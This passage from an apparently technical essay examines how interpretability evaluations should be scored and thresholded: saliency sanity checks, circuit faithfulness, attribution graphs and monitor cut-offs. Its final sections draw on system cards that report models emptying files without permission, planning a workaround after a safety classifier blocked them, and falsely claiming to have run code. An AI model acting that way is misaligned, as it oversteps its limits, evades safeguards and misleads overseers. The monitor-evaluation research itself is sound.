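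The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as methods that failed. Their maps did not depend on the weights or the training data, even though both methods had done well on other metrics. A map that mostly traces the outlines in a picture can look convincing regardless of what the network has learned.

Later work found that whether a method passes the test depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images containing several objects, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one model to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps looked clearly different from those for a random model. Plain gradients passed too, so the modified test gave no reason to prefer either method. In ordinary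 photographs, the object usually stands out whether or not the network has learned to recognise it, which may be why the original test was harder to pass.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified was sensitive to randomised weights, but that the results also depended on how the researchers drew those weights. For integrated gradients on one image classifier, randomising the last layer was enough to bring the rank correlation between the original and new maps close to zero.

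As with null baselines for dictionaries, failing this test is more informative than passing it. If a method gives the same map for a trained network and a random one on some task, its maps can't explain what the trained network learned about that task. But a method can pass just because its maps depend on the weights, so even noise computed from the weights would pass.

### How much behaviour a circuit keeps

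To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, overwriting those activations with values that carry no information about the specific input. They then measure faithfulness as the share of the model's behaviour that remains.

The most studied circuit in a language model is one that Wang and colleagues described in 2022. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the indirect object, "Mary". Before a model computes probabilities, it gives each possible next token a raw score called a logit. Let $M$ be the gap between the logits for "Mary" and "John" in the full model and $C$ the same gap when only the circuit is intact. Averaging over many sentences,

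$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{\mathbb{E}[M]} \times 100\%$$

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes how Wang and colleagues obtained the circuit's score of 87%. They replaced the activation of each component outside the circuit with its average over sentences that mention three different people, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". This removes information about who the indirect object is but keeps what the sentences have in common, such as that a name should come next.

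Wang and colleagues reported the 87% as a result and had not set a pass mark. *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* explains that their criterion required a small gap between the circuit's performance and the full model's but did not define "small".

Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied the test.

| Change to the test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate individual connections instead of whole components | Much higher |
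| Overwrite with activations from one other sentence instead of an average | Lower |
| Ablate at every token position, not just those the circuit leaves out | Lower |
| Average over more three-name sentences | Higher |
| Use only sentences that name the giver first | Higher |
| Compute a percentage for each sentence, then average | Much higher |

Wang and colleagues defined their circuit by its connections and token positions, so the version of the test that ablates connections at specific positions fits their hypothesis best. The circuit's median score on that version was well over 100%. A score above 100% means the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does, so it doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour accurately either.

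The averaging method, in the last row of the table, can change the result substantially. Suppose the full model's logit gap is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's gaps are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average gap by the full model's gives 89%, while averaging the two sentences' percentages, 75% and 200%, gives 138%.

Scores also varied widely between sentences, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points and a few outliers reaching tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case along with the average. They found similar sensitivity to the test in two other published circuits.

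Miller and colleagues show that there may be no single correct ablation for deciding what belongs in a circuit. They used a tiny network built from a known program, which reports what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection carries only the position of each token. If researchers overwrite this connection with zeros, the position is lost and the network fails, so the connection counts as part of the circuit. It doesn't count if they overwrite it with the activation from another input, because the position is the same and nothing changes. Three automatic methods for finding circuits had seemed to make mistakes on this network and another like it, but all three recovered the circuits perfectly once Miller and colleagues defined the right answer with the same kind of ablation that the methods used.

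A cut-off of 87% means little unless it specifies the ablation, because the ablation determines what is tested. Overwriting activations with zeros tests whether a circuit can do everything the sentence requires, including working out that a name comes next. Overwriting them with averages tests only whether the circuit picks the right name.

It also needs a limit on size, because a circuit that contains the whole model is perfectly faithful. Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark for interpretability methods that covers four tasks and five models. For circuits, as *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains, entrants submit circuits of several sizes or a ranking of components, and the benchmark computes the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. If $f(k)$ is the faithfulness of a circuit containing a share $k$ of the model, with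 1 for a perfect match, two versions of the score are

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(k)\rvert\,dk$$

CPR rewards circuits that perform the task well, even if they outperform the full model. CMD measures distance from the full model's performance, so lower is better, and a circuit at 140% of that performance scores as badly as one at 60%. This makes CMD the better metric for explaining the model. Using the whole curve avoids having to pick one circuit size, but it measures how well a method ranks components, so it doesn't provide an acceptance threshold for a particular circuit.

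A small, faithful circuit can still omit part of the mechanism. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) analyses circuits as logic gates and finds that OR gates typically link backup paths, either of which is enough to produce the behaviour. If a circuit includes only one of two such paths, its faithfulness could be 100%, but disabling that path would not stop the behaviour because the other path would still produce it.

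### Scores for attribution graphs

Circuits built from whole attention heads and MLPs are coarse, because each one of these components has many functions. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses smaller parts, the latents of a trained transcoder. A transcoder is related to the dictionary, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a few active latents. In the paper's cross-layer version, a latent can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and every later one.

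Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard because Ameisen and colleagues used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident.

To explain a single output, they add the transcoder's errors back in as fixed quantities and freeze the attention patterns, which determine the earlier tokens each position draws on. These steps guarantee that the output matches the original exactly, so the match is not evidence for the explanation. They draw the result as an attribution graph, whose arrows show how strongly the prompt's tokens, the active latents and the errors influence one another and the output.

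Two scores measure how much of the graph consists of latents and how much of unexplained error. Let $A_{ts}$ be the share of node $t$'s input that comes directly from node $s$, ignoring signs. The total influence along paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens rather than to error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that doesn't come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

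The replacement score is much stricter than completeness when paths are long. Suppose every node in a chain gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error node. Completeness is 0.80 however long the chain is, but the replacement score is $0.8^n$ for $n$ steps, which is 0.64 for two steps and 0.41 for four.

The table gives some published values. They come from different models and prompts, so only the first two rows are directly comparable.

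| Work | What it scored | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ameisen and colleagues | Cross-layer transcoder, one example prompt | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Ameisen and colleagues | Separate transcoder for each layer, same prompt | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| *CLT-Forge* | Cross-layer transcoders for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | about 0.8 | about 0.95 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B, 100 prompts | 0.617 | 0.902 |

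*CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a software library and reports its values to show that the library reproduces earlier implementations. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the transcoder use more of its active latents for the layers hardest to reconstruct. This improved reconstruction and raised both scores, as one would expect, since smaller errors give the error nodes less influence.

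None of these works derives a cut-off. Ameisen and colleagues use the scores to compare transcoders and to flag prompts on which the method works badly, and say they don't treat them as "fundamental quantities to be optimized". They also remove minor nodes from each graph, using a threshold they call arbitrary. On one prompt, the default setting kept 55 nodes and gave a completeness of 0.70, while a setting that removed fewer nodes kept 236 and gave 0.87. Definitions of the scores also vary, so a reader comparing two scores needs to know how each defines error. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), for example, uses a version from Neuronpedia in which only latents that the user has put into labelled groups count as explained.

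### What the graph scores leave out

Freezing the attention patterns removes them from the explanation without adding to the error, so a graph can score well and still omit the main step. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later continues "feeling sad, Aunt". Their graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but not how the model found the right earlier word.

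High scores also don't show that the transcoder works the way the model does. To test this, Ameisen and colleagues deleted latents one at a time over 20 prompts and compared the effect on later latents with the influence the graph predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made matching changes to the original model and the version with the transcoder. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers.

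When these interventions freeze attention, a latent's direct effect on the next one will almost certainly match the graph, because both come from the same fixed weights. Effects further along the chain provide the informative test. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* adds a useful control by intervening on an equal number of random latents from the same layers.

A transcoder can also produce the right output through a different computation from the model's. A toy problem in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online series of interpretability papers, uses a model that computes absolute values with two neurons, one for positive numbers and one for negative numbers. If one number appears very often in the data, a transcoder could dedicate a latent to that number and output a memorized answer.

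*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports a related failure in a toy model of logical operations whose true circuit is known. The model computed its answer in several steps, but the cross-layer transcoder represented these steps as a sum of one-step circuits with the same output. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this, presumably because skipping intermediate steps requires fewer active latents. This was a one-week project, and its evidence from real language models is preliminary.

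This failure would raise the replacement score. In the chain example, shortening the path from four steps to two raises the score from 0.41 to 0.64 without explaining any step better. Ameisen and colleagues present shorter paths as an advantage because they make graphs easier to read, but acknowledge the risk. On an analogy about capital cities, the average path was 2.3 steps long with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate transcoders. Some of the cross-layer transcoder's lead in replacement score may therefore come from shortcuts that the model doesn't take.

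Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, give another reason to doubt the replacement score. They kept only the most active neurons in the MLPs of Gemma 3 4B and trained a linear correction to the output. This matched the original model's predictions more closely than transcoders did, despite reconstructing the MLP outputs much less accurately. Yet at practical levels of sparsity, attribution graphs built from neurons had lower replacement scores than graphs built from the *Gemma Scope* transcoders. Like loss recovered, the replacement score means little without the number of active units, since keeping every neuron would give the maximum score of 1.

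Transcoders still have advantages, such as representing specific two-word phrases far better. Several groups have also re-implemented attribution graphs and, according to Neuronpedia, reproduced many of the original findings. The evidence supports using the graphs to generate hypotheses, which is how Ameisen and colleagues mostly use them, but not accepting a mechanism just because its graph scored 0.8.

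Researchers sometimes draw stronger conclusions from a close match in outputs than it supports. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) found no circuit for one memory function in a model with 0.6 billion parameters. The replacement model agreed with the original on 98.7% of next tokens, and the paper concludes that this rules out a poor transcoder as the explanation. Such close agreement makes a grossly inaccurate transcoder unlikely, but a transcoder can predict the right token by a different mechanism, so the model could still contain a circuit that the attribution graph doesn't show.

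### Matching a model to an algorithm

In the most ambitious explanations, researchers claim that a model carries out a particular algorithm. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger et al., 2023) tests such claims with interchange interventions. In one task, the model is given two pairs of objects and must decide whether the pairs have the same status, meaning that both match or neither does. A natural algorithm checks whether the first pair matches, then whether the second does, and compares the two answers.

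The test for the left pair has four steps:

1. Run the network on a base input such as A, A, B, C. The left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "false".
2. Run it on a source input whose left pair doesn't match, such as D, E, F, F.
3. Copy the part of the activation that supposedly stores "the left pair matches" from the source run into the base run.
4. Compare the network's new answer with the algorithm's. The algorithm now has two pairs that don't match, so its answer is "true".

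Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of $N$ such swaps on which the two agree. If $\hat{y}_n$ is the network's answer after swap $n$ and $y_n$ is the algorithm's,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_n = y_n]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the answers agree and 0 if they don't. On a balanced yes-or-no task, guessing scores about 50%.

It is difficult to find the right part of the activation to copy, so Geiger and colleagues train an alignment map to find it. The map transforms the activation, the researcher swaps some of the transformed numbers, and the inverse map turns the result back into an activation. Geiger and colleagues allow only linear maps that rotate or reflect the space, so they assume that the network stores each variable in its own set of directions. Mueller and colleagues found that this method located variables better than any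 other they tested, while dictionary latents did no better than ordinary neurons.

Some information in networks may not be linear, which is a reason to allow more flexible maps. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if there is no limit on flexibility, then under fairly mild conditions any algorithm that solves the same task as a network aligns with it perfectly, and so passes the test. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Every layer must keep different inputs distinct and be able to lead to every possible output. The network must also have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

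If each input produces a different activation, a flexible enough map can recover the input from the activation, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and produce a new activation that makes the later layers give the required answer. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performed.

Sutter and colleagues showed that such maps can be learned in practice, even for networks that don't solve the task. On the task with four objects, linear maps scored much lower in the third layer than in earlier ones, which might suggest where the network uses each variable. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps. A randomly initialised network scored more than 80%.

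The next test used Pythia language models and sentences like those used to study the indirect-object circuit. The algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names appear. Non-linear maps reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. The maps also aligned the algorithm with two small trained models that never learned the task. The algorithm would therefore have passed a cut-off of 95%, or even 100%, as an explanation of networks with random weights.

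The test sentences were held out from training, but they used the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the map no longer worked on the random version of Pythia-410M. On the trained version, non-linear maps still aligned perfectly and linear ones fairly well. The maps for the random model had apparently learned something specific to the training names.

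A practical safeguard is therefore to test the map on entities it wasn't trained on and to run the same procedure on a random model. Support for this safeguard is limited so far, because the experiment covers only one model and one task. The theorem doesn't contradict it, because the existence of a perfect map doesn't imply that training will find one that generalises.

The other option is to restrict the test to linear maps. In Pythia-410M, the linear score rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most flexible map scored near 100% throughout. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but say they can't formally justify preferring the linear result. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so, like powerful probes, they may have learned part of the task themselves.

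*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports substantial improvements in locating variables on the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues from methods that used non-linear functions in training. Some of that gain may reflect better access to what the models store, and some may come from the non-linear functions themselves. Scoring the same methods on randomly initialised models, with unfamiliar entities in the test set, would help separate the two.

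## How to set a threshold that can be defended

Someone who must accept or reject a tool can combine the checks so far into a procedure with seven steps:

1. Name the use and the error that would matter most. A probe can be good enough to choose which replies a person reads but far too weak to block users automatically. Without a stated use, nobody can tell whether a score of 0.9 is high or low.
2. Pick a metric tied to that use. Probing accuracy suits a detector, while a dictionary for steering needs a test that changes the latents. When Chanin shuffled a dictionary's directions, its probing score didn't change, so a team that relied on probing could accept a dictionary that steers towards the wrong concepts.
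3. Measure a null baseline and a ceiling, which is the score of the best simple supervised method. A team without a null may credit training with what a random version could do. A team without a ceiling may adopt a complicated tool when a simpler one works better.
4. Rescale the score so that the null is 0 and the ceiling is 1. Raw scores from tests with different floors can look similar and mean very different things.
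5. Estimate the noise by repeating both the evaluation and the training with new seeds. When Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka dictionaries on one-latent probing, each of the three training seeds gave a different winner.
6. Fix the cut-off before scoring the candidate. A researcher who tries six values of L0 on five metrics has 30 chances to pass. If a useless dictionary had an independent 5% chance each time, it would pass at least once in 79% of such searches.
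7. Test the tool on data of another kind. A team that had tested the best-known deception probe design only on models instructed to lie would have deployed a probe that barely beat guessing on models trained to conceal something.

A team can measure the null, the ceiling and most of the noise before it scores the candidate, and use them to choose the cut-off.

### The rescaled score

The formula is

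$$R = \frac{\text{score} - \text{null}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{null}}$$

A tool that only matches the null scores 0, and one that matches the supervised method scores 1. Scores can also fall below 0 or above 1.

Explanation scores show why this helps. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues built, a language model judges whether each of 14 passages activates a latent. Four of them do, and the other 10 are chosen at random, so always answering "no" scores about 0.71. Korznikov and colleagues used equal numbers of activating and silent passages, so the same strategy scores 0.50. If we rescale scores so that always answering "no" gets 0 and a perfect score stays at 1, 0.84 becomes 0.44 in the 14-passage version and 0.68 in the balanced one. The dictionary with random weights that Chanin tested scored 0.69 on the 14-passage version, slightly worse than always answering "no".

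Like loss recovered, the rescaled score $R$ depends on the baseline, so a report should also give the raw score, the null and the ceiling. Dividing by the distance between null and ceiling also magnifies noise. If they are only 0.05 apart, an error of 0.01 in the raw score becomes an error of 0.2 in $R$, and the team should find another metric.

### A worked decision

A team might claim that a dictionary detects concepts better because training found good directions for its latents. On one-latent probing, Korznikov and colleagues' trained dictionary scored 0.72, and the one with a frozen decoder scored 0.69. The 0.03 gap is below Chanin's smallest reliable difference of 0.035, so these scores alone don't support the claim.

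We assume an ordinary probe on the whole activation would score 0.95, and we use that as the ceiling. The rescaled score is then 0.03/0.26, or 0.12. The smallest reliable difference on the same scale is 0.13, so the team can't distinguish its result from zero and should not make the claim.

The noise figure in this decision comes from Chanin, who measured it on a different dictionary, with about 65,000 latents, for the same model and layer. On another dictionary for that layer, with about 16,000 latents, the scores varied less, and the same formula gives a smallest reliable difference of about 0.016, so the gap of 0.03 would pass. The first dictionary is closer in size to the candidate, which has 73,728 latents, but the team should measure the noise on the candidate itself. This takes little compute. Karvonen and colleagues report that sparse probing takes about 15 minutes to set up and 3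 minutes per dictionary on one consumer GPU.

Repeating the evaluation does not measure how much scores vary between training runs. Across three seeds, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.026 for the trained dictionary and 0.014 for the frozen one. From these figures, we calculate that the two averages would have to differ by about 0.05 for the difference to be reliable. The claim therefore fails even if the evaluation noise is as low as it was on the smaller dictionary.

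The explanation scores give the team only uncertain support, because the gap between 0.90 and 0.87 could be noise. The gap exceeds the smallest reliable difference of 0.016, but that figure comes from averages over 1,000 latents on the 14-passage test, whereas Korznikov and colleagues scored 200 latents once on the balanced test. On the smaller of his two dictionaries, Chanin measured a standard deviation of 0.003 when he scored 1,000 latents and 0.010 when he scored 200. With the larger standard deviation, the smallest reliable difference is at least 0.04, which is more than the gap. The two comparisons also use different nulls, because the 0.87 comes from the soft-frozen dictionary.

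The choice of null matters a good deal for the rescaled probing score:

| Null | Null score | Rescaled score of the trained dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Dictionary with a frozen encoder | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| One entry of the activation itself | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Dictionary with a frozen decoder | 0.69 | 0.12 |

The ceiling matters less here. Moving it to 0.90 or 1.00 changes the last row only to 0.14 or 0.10.

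Each null tests a different claim. The frozen encoder shows how well random firing patterns detect concepts. The trained dictionary beat it by 0.08, a statistically significant difference, so the team could claim that training improved the latents' firing patterns. A team that only needs a detector should instead compare its best latent with the ceiling, which is the score of an ordinary probe. If the probe scores 0.95 and the latent 0.72, the team should use the probe.

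The measured ceiling for causal editing comes from a supervised method trained by Karvonen and colleagues, which scored 0.87 on the test that tries to move Paris to Japan. The trained dictionary scored 0.72. On a scale where the baseline is 0 and the ceiling is 1, that score becomes 0.53 if the baseline is the frozen decoder, which scored 0.55, but −0.07 if it is the soft-frozen decoder, which scored 0.73. The soft-frozen directions can partly adapt during training, so the negative result doesn't show that the trained dictionary learned nothing.

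### What published protocols include

Korznikov and colleagues propose a minimal protocol for anyone who uses standard metrics to argue that a dictionary learned meaningful features:

1. Train the three frozen baselines alongside the candidate, with the same data and settings.
2. Score all four dictionaries on the metrics used in the argument.
3. Repeat with several seeds where feasible.
4. Read the gap on each metric separately instead of giving a single verdict.

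Karvonen and colleagues advise training dictionaries at several L0 values between 20 and 200, along with directly comparable baselines, because many scores depend strongly on L0. A new design tested at an L0 of 150 might seem to beat an old one tested at 50 only because the metric gives higher scores at higher L0. Their causal editing scores, for instance, were best at an L0 above 400, though latents were often easier for people to interpret at lower values.

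The two protocols complement each other, but running both takes a lot of GPU time. At 12 hours per dictionary, a candidate and three baselines with three seeds each would take six days, and repeating this at five values of L0 would take 30 days. A team with less time could choose L0 from a sweep with one seed, then run the full comparison at that value only, using new seeds and fresh test data.

Neither protocol includes a cut-off or requires a supervised ceiling for every metric, and both keep the metrics separate. Separate metrics are sensible for a benchmark with many kinds of users, but someone deciding whether to deploy a tool needs a yes or no answer. They can base the decision on the metric closest to their use and report the others as context.

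### Three uses with different needs

| Use | Error that matters most | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploring for hypotheses | Overlooking a real pattern | Useful leads per hour of reading | Reading random samples, or simple word counts |
| Monitoring | Missing bad cases, or flooding reviewers with alarms | Recall for a fixed number of alarms on realistic traffic | An ordinary probe, or a language model that reads the text |
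| A safety claim about a model | Believing something false about the model | Effects of interventions, and the share of planted faults found | Random directions, and models known not to have the fault |

A researcher who is exploring can accept a dictionary with many bad latents, because a false lead wastes only the time it takes to check. A strict cut-off could do more harm by removing the occasional latent that would have revealed something new. There is also usually no ceiling to compare scores against, because nobody has labels yet. But a lead needs its own test on fresh data before the researcher reports it as a finding.

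For monitoring, the cut-off can come from costs. If checking an alarm costs $c$ and catching a bad case is worth $v$, checking pays on average when

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} > \frac{c}{v}$$

Suppose checking an alarm costs $5 and catching a bad case is worth $1,000. The monitor pays for itself if more than 0.5% of its alarms are real. The deception alarm in the earlier example, with 0.94% real alarms, would pass. If catching a case were worth only $200, the required share would be 2.5% and the alarm would fail. These values are hard to estimate, but if a team writes them down, others can dispute specific assumptions, which they can't do with a customary 1% false-positive rate.

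Safety claims need the strictest evidence, especially claims that a model lacks some dangerous property. A tool that finds nothing supports such a claim only if it would probably have found the property had it been there. The team has to plant the property in other models, or find models known to have it, and measure how often the tool detects it. Testing only for false alarms isn't enough, because a tool that never flags anything would pass that test.

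### Interpretability evidence in system cards

Anthropic's system cards, its reports on new models, include all three uses. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes dictionaries, attribution graphs and a method for describing activations in words as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". This use is exploratory and needs no strict threshold.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a monitor for transcripts from the model's training. Researchers chose latents for concepts such as deception and unsafe behaviour. They flagged a transcript when a latent's strongest activation reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered out uninteresting ones, such as fiction about the concept. People reviewed the most concerning groups.

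A cut-off at the 99th percentile controls how many transcripts go to the next stage, but it doesn't measure how many problems the monitor misses. The number of transcripts flagged also depends on the number of latents. If each of 50 latents had its own 99th-percentile cut-off and they fired independently, about 39% of ordinary transcripts would trigger at least one. This is acceptable for finding cases to read, because reviewers can check each one. In one flagged transcript, a latent labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired as the model emptied files it had no tool to delete. Whether or not the label was right, the transcript showed that the training task had a bug.

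In the same card, Anthropic makes a stronger claim about the model itself, that active latents often indicated some awareness that a transgressive action was unsafe or against the rules. When researchers steered with such latents, some made destructive actions more likely in certain contexts and less likely in others, apparently by making the transgression more salient to the model. Steering is better evidence than a label because it shows that the direction affects behaviour, but the label alone would not have been enough to predict these mixed effects.

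For descriptions in words, Anthropic warns that the method can invent details, but treats consistent mentions of a concept, especially across several tokens, as "solid evidence" that the model represents it. Earlier work on natural language autoencoders found that claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often right, which gives this rule some support. However, neighbouring activations share most of their context, so they can easily lead to the same mistake. Researchers could establish a null by running the method on similar transcripts without the concept and counting how often the descriptions still mention the concept consistently.

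One case shows why it helps to decide in advance what will count as evidence. After a safety classifier blocked a model from writing a dangerous setting into a script, the model planned a workaround. Latents for policy violations and secrecy fired, but the verbal descriptions indicated that the model saw the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the latents track the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so is wrong. This is plausible, but the researchers reached that conclusion after seeing both results. When the interpretation is this flexible, almost any combination of results could fit some account of what the model was aware of.

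In the summary of its June card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic similarly wrote that interpretability analyses indicate the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive". To defend a threshold for such a claim, researchers would need to know how often the same analysis indicates this awareness when the model takes similar but harmless actions.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) uses interpretability to check whether the behavioural tests are reliable. A Claude-based investigator read transcripts using a natural language autoencoder and looked for differences between the model's activations and what the model wrote. Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed them. The patterns included leaving out an important caveat and knowingly making something up. Anthropic concludes that none of them indicates a significant misalignment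 concern.

Readers can check some of the examples more fully than others. In one, the model wrote that its new game strategy won "in my runs", but according to the descriptions, it had never run anything. The transcript confirms this, because the model had no tool for running code. In another, the descriptions presented a long conversation with a distressed user as a graded exercise, although neither the prompts nor the model's replies mentioned grading. The model did later consider in its visible reasoning whether the scenario was a test, but this is weak support for the descriptions of much earlier tokens.

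The analysis is useful for finding such cases, but it can't support a general claim that the model has no serious hidden problem. It has no error rate or null, and it covers only transcripts that other monitoring had already flagged, mostly from an early version of the model. Researchers could strengthen it by applying the same pipeline to models with planted secrets and reporting the share of secrets it finds. They should also include people or tools that don't rely on Claude, since Claude models did both the investigating and the grouping and may share blind spots. The card's overall assessment also draws on thousands of behavioural tests.

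### When the metric becomes a target

A threshold that worked when researchers set it can stop working once people optimise for the metric. The clearest case is training directly on the metric, as happens with loss recovered when dictionaries are trained on the model's output.

Picking the best of many candidates has a similar effect, even without training on the metric. Suppose a researcher tries ten variants of a design that are equally good on average, and their scores vary between training runs as much as those of the trained dictionary in the worked example. The best of the ten will typically score about 0.04 above the average by luck, which is more than the 0.03 gap between the trained and frozen dictionaries. Retraining the winner from new seeds removes this advantage. Retraining doesn't help if the winner really does improve the metric but in a way that is useless for the task, so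 the researcher also needs a second metric that wasn't used in the selection.

Monitors can lose their value in the same way. Anthropic states that it never used the activations of latents as a direct training signal for Claude Mythos Preview, though it sometimes fixed training problems that the monitor revealed. This is much safer than training the model to keep the latents inactive, which could teach it to represent deception in some other way. Still, repeated fixes can make a monitor look better than it is. Suppose a training process has 100 faults and the monitor can detect 80 of them. Once developers fix those 80, the monitor detects nothing, but the 20 faults it can't detect remain.

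Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for the same model includes a section on the risks of "contamination or 'Goodharting'". One safeguard is to keep some detectors and planted faults away from the people who train the model, and use them only for the final decision. If developers then fix what a reserved detector finds, that detector no longer provides independent evidence, and they need a new one for the next model.
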